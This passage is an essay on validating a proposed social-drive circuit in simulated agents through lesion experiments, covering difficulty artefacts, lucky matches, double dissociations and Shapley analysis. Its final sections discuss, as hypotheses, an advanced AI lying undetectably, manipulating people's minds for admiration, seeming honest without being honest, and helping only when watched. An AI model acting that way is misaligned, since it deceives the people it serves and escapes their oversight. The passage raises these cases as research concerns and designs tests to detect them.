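A lesion that harms all abilities equally can look like specifically social damage if the social test is harder than the others. Davies describes Karl Lashley's finding that destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex seriously disrupted its running of a complex maze, while destroying up to half did not affect its performance in a simpler one. This difference does not show that rats have a separate brain centre for complex mazes.

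A short calculation shows how large the illusion can be. Let the chance of success at a task be

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and suppose that a lesion lowers the agent's ability at everything from 4 to 3. On a foraging task of difficulty 0, success falls from 98 to 95 per cent. On a sharing task of difficulty 3, it falls from 73 to 50 per cent. Sharing has lost 23 points and foraging 3, although the lesion has nothing to do with other agents.

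Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall how they came to suspect this problem in research on schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia do worse than others on almost every kind of task. The gap is widest on tasks that measure ability most reliably and on which people's scores vary most, which tend to be moderately difficult. Chapman and Chapman found that surprisingly many apparently specific deficits came from this effect.

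A task that is too easy or too hard can also hide a real deficit. The *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found that scores were close to the maximum on 39 per cent of tasks without emotional content and 23 per cent of emotional ones. Patients' extra difficulty with emotion was 0.22 standard deviations when scores had room to vary and 0.06 when they were near the maximum, though this contrast fell just short of statistical significance. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* explains that tasks that are too hard also measure ability imprecisely and shrink the differences between groups.

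Chapman and Chapman's remedy is to match tasks for difficulty and reliability. In the food world, the agent could carry food past the same barriers either to its own store or to its partner. The experimenter would adjust the distances until intact agents succeeded about three-quarters of the time at both tasks, with a similar spread of scores, and then retest each agent to check that its scores stayed about the same. As a final check, the experimenter could add noise to the whole network. If this general damage lowers sharing much more than storing, the tasks are not yet matched.

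### Matches by luck

With enough lesions to choose from, an experimenter will find one that resembles patients by accident. Suppose that a random lesion has an even chance of agreeing with each of five yes-or-no findings. It agrees with all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Five factors at four strengths give 20 lesions, and the probability that at least one of them matches completely is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

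Applying each of the 20 lesions at three different ages makes 60 attempts and raises the probability to 0.85. Having more findings to match lowers the probability, to about 0.02 with ten findings and 20 lesions.

These figures assume that the findings are independent of one another and that the lesions are too, but neither is true in the example. Any agent that gives up food worth 0.5 will also give up food worth 0.3, so those two findings carry less information than two independent ones. If five findings carry only as much information as three independent ones, the probability of a lucky match among 20 lesions rises from 0.47 to 0.93. Similar lesions make a lucky match less likely, because halving k and halving A amount to one attempt.

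The experimenter can run many random lesions and count how often they match, rather than assume that the probability of a match is one half. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of check with their picture-naming model.

### Rules to fix in advance

Naming one lesion before the first run reduces the number of attempts from 20 to one, and the chance of a lucky match from 0.47 to 0.03. The written prediction should be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a researcher could predict that halving social arousal before training will put the switching point for a friend between 0.3 and 0.5, leave the detour for the agent's own food within one standard deviation of normal, and not affect predictions of the partner's moves. Patterson and colleagues warn against running the experiment first and then looking for the measure that favours the theory.

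Exploring many lesions is reasonable if the experimenter reports all of them. A reader who sees only the best result will think it had a 3 per cent chance of arising by luck, when the chance was actually 47 per cent. The same applies to selecting runs. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result based on five runs, and came much closer to the published curves when they kept only the best five of their 30 runs. They call this bad practice and did it only to see whether it would explain why their results differed from the published ones.

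The experimenter should keep some findings out of the search for a lesion. If the experimenter picks a lesion using five findings and then tests it on five others, a lesion that matched the first five by chance has a 1/32 probability of matching the rest. Published findings are less suitable for the second test because the experimenter has probably read them. New measurements would be much better, such as how much people with psychopathy will give up to help a friend.

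Finally, the same intact circuit must be used for all three conditions. If the experimenter could choose among four versions of the circuit for each condition, with 20 lesions of each version, there would be 80 attempts per condition, and the probability of matching all three by luck would be about 0.78. With one fixed circuit and 20 lesions for each condition, the probability is about 0.10, and with one named lesion for each, it is 1 in 32,768. There is also a scientific reason for the rule, which is that people with psychopathy, Williams syndrome and amygdala damage all depart from the same human design.

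A rehearsal would show whether the tests can identify a lesion. A colleague who knows the circuit gets the unlabelled scores and tries to name the damage. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) shows how such scores can mislead, using a small electronic circuit that can either copy its input or hold one value. Of 30 lesions, five abolished only copying, nine only holding and 16 both. Anyone working from these scores would naturally infer that each task has a separate part, although the circuit has no such parts.

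### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Task too hard | Intact agents do not help either, as happened with Sanyal's agent when survival took more energy |
| Task too easy | Intact and lesioned agents both score close to the maximum |
| General damage | Foraging and movement get worse along with helping |
| Poor tuning | A different learning rate restores the lesioned agent's foraging, and perhaps its helping |
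| Unequal practice | Lesioned agents have taken fewer steps in training |
| Workaround | Helping drops after the lesion and then recovers, while the damaged signal stays off |
| Mixed outcomes | Scores form two clusters, and the average falls in the gap between them |
| Missing runs | The analysis contains fewer agents than the experimenter trained |
| Lucky match | The agent fits the findings used to choose its lesion and fails the others |

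Poor tuning is easy to overlook. Researchers usually tune an agent's learning settings while all its parts are working, but Patterson and colleagues point out that the same settings may not suit an agent with a part missing. The experimenter should tune each version separately, using only non-social tasks so that the tuning cannot directly restore or remove helping.

Unequal training is a particular risk in food-sharing worlds, where a run may end when the partner starves. Selfish agents then have short runs, so they get much less training than other agents over the same number of runs. Training every agent for the same total number of steps solves this.

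A lesion may have worked even if the agent finds a workaround. Davies notes that patients, too, may relearn a task by using intact abilities in a new way. An agent without sympathy might start feeding its partner again just to draw the partner away from a food store. Removing that advantage would show whether the agent was helping because of it or out of sympathy.

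## What a match with patients shows about the circuit

A researcher can tune many different circuits until an agent shares food, makes friends and avoids enemies much as healthy people do, so normal behaviour is weak evidence for any one of them. The main argument for lesion tests is that nobody has tuned the circuit to go wrong in a particular way. If damage to one part produces the pattern seen in Williams syndrome, that match is therefore stronger evidence for the circuit than normal behaviour is.

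Experiments on the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* show that normal behaviour can hide differences between animals' neural circuits. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* reports that cutting one bundle of nerve fibres stops about half of these animals from swimming. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) traced the difference to the strength of a single inhibitory synapse. Artificially changing its strength changed how much the injury impaired swimming, but did not affect swimming in uninjured animals.

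Plaut and Shallice argue similarly from their damaged reading networks. They take the striking resemblance between the networks' errors and patients' errors as support for the view that the human mind works on similar principles. This is a more modest claim than saying the brain contains their network.

A match with patients is weaker evidence for the circuit if the designer had those patients in mind. Blair developed his model to explain psychopathy, so an agent built on it should become callous when damaged, and that result would provide little evidence for the model. A match with a condition the designer had not considered would be much stronger evidence.

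### A double dissociation without separate parts

Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as a sign of two separate parts. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this inference with a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. The network has no separate component for any kind of word, yet damaging it could selectively impair either abstract or concrete words.

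Patients show the same pattern. One, CAV, could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. Another, PW, could read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why the network behaves like both. Like Hinton and Shallice's network, it has clean-up units that correct a rough first version of a word's meaning. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units have more information to use. The network therefore comes to rely on clean-up for concrete words and on the direct connections from the letters for abstract ones. Cutting connections near the letters impairs abstract words most, while cutting connections to the clean-up units impairs concrete words most.

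Bullinaria replies that he and Plaut disagree mainly about terminology. The two damaged sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and whether to call them "modules" depends on the definition. So a double dissociation can still show that two injuries affected different things, but not that the brain has separate parts for abstract and concrete words.

Even if some patients had lost only sympathy and others only the wish for approval, that would not prove that the two are separate drives. Separate drives would be the obvious explanation, but Byrnes's single circuit could also produce much of that pattern if people differ in how they respond to eye contact and to weaker cues.

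Plaut also warns against relying on single patients. Lesions of the same size had different effects on his network, and random damage at either site could produce either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in another single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers mainly report the most striking patients, their cases will come from those tails. This is a particular concern with S.M., whose results make up a whole column of the amygdala profile.

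Such accidents are most common in small networks, where one unit can do much of the work. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as he and Chater enlarged their networks. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. (Plaut's network had only ten in each hidden layer.)

Bullinaria also describes a check on the patients' scores. If one patient does worse than the other on both tasks, the two may have different amounts of the same damage. CAV and PW pass this check, since each did better than the other on one kind of word. The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that no general rule lets researchers infer the structure of the mind from double dissociations, and that they have to judge each case on its merits.

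### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesion experiments on a device that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

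Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, and aren't specific to any game. Likewise, a part whose removal stops an agent from sharing food may just help the agent remember where its partner is, and have nothing to do with sympathy.

However, Jonas and Kording tried to infer the chip's design from the effects of damage, whereas testing a proposed circuit with lesions means predicting the effects of damage from the design. Anyone with the correct wiring diagram of the chip could simulate it and find which transistors each game needs, while a wrong diagram would give many wrong predictions. Their study is therefore no argument against testing a circuit with lesions, but it is a serious problem for anyone who infers what the amygdala does from S.M.'s behaviour.

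Jonas and Kording also blame the choice of behaviour, because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. For social drives, this favours narrow tests over a general score for sociability. One such test would measure how quickly an agent notices a stomach ache when a partner appears.

### Damaging parts in combination

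Removing one part at a time can also mislead because parts may compensate for each other or hold each other back. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a clear case in a 19-unit network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

One unit represented the action of doing nothing. An input excited this unit, and a connection from the unit back to itself kept its activity down. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only that connection, the unit became overactive, the agent kept choosing to do nothing, and its score collapsed. Removing the whole unit did no harm. Cutting both the connection and the exciting input restored the score. Neuroscientists have also seen a second lesion repair the effect of the first in cats and people, and call this the Sprague effect.

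S.M. and the South African women may be a related case, since losing the whole amygdala had the opposite effect on fear from losing only its basolateral part. An experimenter who damaged only one part at a time would miss this difference.

Researchers deal with such interactions by damaging many combinations of parts. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, did this with the networks that control evolved agents, simulated creatures produced by artificial selection. They gave each unit a contribution score, choosing the scores that best predicted the effects of multiple lesions. The predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions.

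In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then based the scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. A part's Shapley value is the change in performance from adding it to the parts already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* develops the method for evolved agents.

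A small example shows how this changes the result. Suppose an agent helps a familiar partner if its social drive is working and either an innate detector or a learned predictor detects the partner. The three parts can be added in six orders. Helping starts when the drive is added in four of them, when the detector is added in one, and when the predictor is added in one.

| Part | Loss of helping when only this part is removed | Shapley value |
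|---|---|---|
| Social drive | 100% | 4/6, or 67% |
| Innate detector | 0% | 1/6, or 17% |
| Learned predictor | 0% | 1/6, or 17% |

The Shapley values show that the detector and the predictor both contribute, although single lesions suggest that they do nothing. The values add up to the intact agent's performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that Shapley values still don't show what a part does or how it does it.

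Each added part doubles the number of combinations. The nine removable parts of Byrnes's circuit have 512 combinations, all of which a small simulation could test. For larger systems, researchers test a sample of the combinations. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 56 billion parameters and 256 experts in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025). The intact model solved about 65 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by only 14 per cent, and removing a single important expert lowered it by about as much.

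Combining lesions helps test a proposed circuit because two circuits may respond alike to each lesion alone but differently to pairs. Patients with comparable combinations of damage are hard to find. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the Shapley method to stroke patients, whose injuries involve varying combinations of 16 brain regions. The few people with selective amygdala damage cannot provide that variety.

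### Could the circuit have failed?

Different circuits can also produce the same deficits when damaged. Bullinaria describes one patient who read regular and invented words perfectly but only 47 per cent of irregular words, and another who read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers explain these two patients with two reading routes that work side by side, and others with parts that work one after another. Different kinds of damage can be hard to distinguish too. In Bullinaria and Chater's networks, removing units, removing connections, weakening all connections and adding noise had very similar effects.

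Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit means little unless the reader also knows what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was likely in the first place. They know of no theory supported mainly by good fits that has led to demonstrable progress in psychology.

Under Byrnes's theory of the circuit, differences in how people respond to eye contact could explain either a strong wish for approval with little compassion or the reverse. Since the theory fits both results, neither is much evidence for it.

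However, the simplified formula implies that sympathy and the wish for approval depend on the same factors when two people are face to face. Changing any one factor therefore should not produce somebody who longs for a friend's admiration in person but feels nothing when that friend is hurt in front of them. If researchers looked for such people and found none, that would support the circuit, whereas finding many would probably mean that Byrnes needs a second circuit.

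*Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) calls a test strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it. An experimenter can estimate a test's strength before looking at any patients. Seven yes-or-no tests allow 128 patterns of results. If the permitted lesions of a circuit produce only six of those patterns, a match with one of them is impressive. If they produce 90, a match is unimpressive because searching through the lesions will usually find one.

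### The inference in numbers

Suppose that a researcher starts out thinking that a circuit has a 0.20 chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the patients' results:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the results if the circuit is right ÷ their probability if a rival is right)

If the circuit predicts the patients' pattern with probability 0.8 and the rival predicts it with probability 0.6, the odds in favor of the circuit rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and the probability that it is right rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. If the rival instead predicts the pattern with probability 0.05, the odds rise to 4 and the probability to 0.80. The circuit predicts the pattern equally well in both cases, so the evidence is stronger in the second case only because the rival predicts the pattern less well.

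The same rule covers failure:

| Probability of the pattern if the rival is right | Circuit's probability if patients show the pattern | Circuit's probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Several weak matches can add up, but slowly. If three independent findings each had a probability of 0.8 under the circuit and 0.6 under the rival, together they would raise the circuit's probability from 0.20 to 0.37. A single finding that was very unlikely under the rival would raise it far more.

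Most findings about agents so far are weak evidence, because nearly every theory predicts that an agent will stop helping when it loses its concern for others. The design of Sanyal's agent guaranteed this result. A finding would be more useful if Byrnes's circuit predicted it and Blair's did not, for example that some form of damage makes people enjoy an enemy's pain but leaves their sympathy for friends intact.

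The chance that a rival explanation would also match the patients is the hardest number to estimate, because the rivals include every other explanation, even those nobody has thought of. For rivals that exist as programs, the experimenter can measure this chance by running them in the same world, with the same number of permitted lesions, and counting how often they match the patients. This also corrects for matches found by luck when searching through many lesions.

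### When the agent and the patients differ

A damaged agent may fail to behave like patients even if its circuit is right. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, give the example of testing whether coffee makes people alert by having them play a game. If coffee makes some players jittery and they do worse, the fault may lie in the game and not in the theory. In a lesion experiment, there are at least five places to look:

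| Possible source of the mismatch | How to check |
|---|---|
| Environment | Test intact agents first. If they do not behave like healthy people, change the world or the task |
| Clinical data | Repeat the study in new patients, starting with the disputed findings |
| Learning algorithm | Train the same circuit with other algorithms and network sizes, and see whether the mismatch disappears |
| Chosen lesion | Try the other sites, strengths and ages of damage that were listed in advance |
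| Circuit | Put a rival circuit in the same agent and world. Suspect the original if the rival matches and none of the original's permitted lesions does |

The effects of a lesion can depend on the learning algorithm. Dixit and colleagues trained networks of 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large connection weights and some without. All the networks did well when intact. After losing their 40 most important units, those trained with the penalty fell to chance, but those trained without it still got about half of the digits right. A similar training choice, unrelated to the proposed social circuit, could determine how badly losing a predictor affects an agent.

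Learning after the damage also affects how well a network matches patients. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words, and at first the damage affected different kinds of word only slightly differently. Retraining then widened these differences into a strong dissociation like the one in patients. An experimenter who tested an agent immediately after the lesion could therefore reject a circuit that would have matched the patients later.

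If a different lesion of the same circuit matches the patients better, the experimenter has probably guessed wrongly about their injury. But that lesion was chosen because it fit, so it needs testing against new findings. If no lesion of any strength produces the patients' pattern, the circuit itself is probably wrong.

Researchers should make these checks after every result, not only a disappointing one, because the same faults can produce a false match, as when a harsh world makes every agent look callous. They should also set a limit on the checks beforehand. A researcher who would explain away any mismatch did not give the pattern a probability of 0.8, and so cannot treat its appearance as full-strength evidence.

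### Behaving like the human circuit and being it

A good match with patients is evidence that the artificial circuit behaves like the human one, at least for the tasks and kinds of damage compared. Matches on more tasks and with more groups of patients would extend that evidence, but they would not establish that the two circuits are the same, because different circuits could behave in the same way.

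Part of the difficulty is that "the same circuit" could mean that the brain carries out the same computation, or that it does so with the particular cell groups Byrnes names. Behavioural evidence bears more directly on the computation, but researchers have to look inside brains to test the anatomy.

The sea slug research is a good example of the evidence needed, because Sakurai and colleagues intervened on the synapse itself. The equivalent for Byrnes's circuit would be to find the cells that signal "thinking of a conspecific", show that they respond to thoughts or reminders of an absent companion, and then silence them. The animal should lose several social rewards together but still enjoy food. Researchers can rarely do this in people, so they would also need to show that the relevant cell groups are similar in humans and the animal studied.

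### Whether a system built on the circuit would be safe

Showing that an advanced AI system built on the circuit would be safe requires another kind of evidence. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need not resemble a person's, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the system actually has an opportunity to act against people's wishes. On this view, safety does not require a match with human patients. Nor would a match be enough, since people with undamaged social instincts can be cruel. Byrnes would also leave out the rewards for spite and provocation, so the AI's circuit would differ from the one that had matched the patients.

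One of Byrnes's worries about copying human drives, from notes he published in July 2026, is that the drives might lead to different behaviour in a machine, because they normally operate in someone who grows up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Researchers could begin to test this by raising agents with the same circuit in very different simulated bodies and societies.

Another worry is that the system's detectors may misidentify people. They may miss people, leaving the system as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, or respond too widely, so that it spends resources on the supposed welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans specifically, and expects animals to benefit indirectly because most people want them treated well.

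Byrnes thinks that people's concern for others also shifts with what they find pleasant or convenient, so good detectors alone would not determine whom an agent cares about. Someone may start caring about bees because their friends do, or stop thinking about a person whose suffering is upsetting. An experimenter could require the agent to give up more and more to help a partner, and check whether it helps less or stops treating the partner as one. The second result would be a warning that the system might exclude people from its concern when caring about them required sacrifice.

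The right balance between drives is also uncertain. Byrnes hopes that the wish for approval will make a system proud of being honest and respecting other people's choices, and that this pride will restrain it when sympathy makes it want to maximise pleasure. But the system might gradually shift social norms until they permitted what it wanted. He expects that some level of sympathy would matter without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what that level is. Matching human patients would not reveal the right level for a machine with far greater abilities.

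Byrnes is especially uncertain about extreme differences in power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A system much more capable than the people around it might find lies that nobody could detect, and this restraint could then disappear. If it wanted admiration, it might also alter people's minds to get more of it.

Byrnes counters that people try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, whom they cannot deceive or brainwash into approving of them. He also dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, which suggests he values honesty for itself. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme difference in power, but only with the right kind of design. He also thinks a system may learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest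 it seems.

A small simulation can test for a simple form of this problem. The partner would approve of sharing only when it could see the agent hand over food, and a screen would sometimes block its view. Later, the experimenter would let the agent change the partner's expression directly. An agent that shares only when the partner can see it, or makes a starving partner smile, has learned to pursue signs of approval rather than the partner's welfare.

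No patients can serve as a comparison for this test, because none have had that kind of power over other people. A bad result would be a clear warning about the circuit, but a good result would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because a small agent can misuse only the powers its programmer gives it, while an advanced system might invent new ones.
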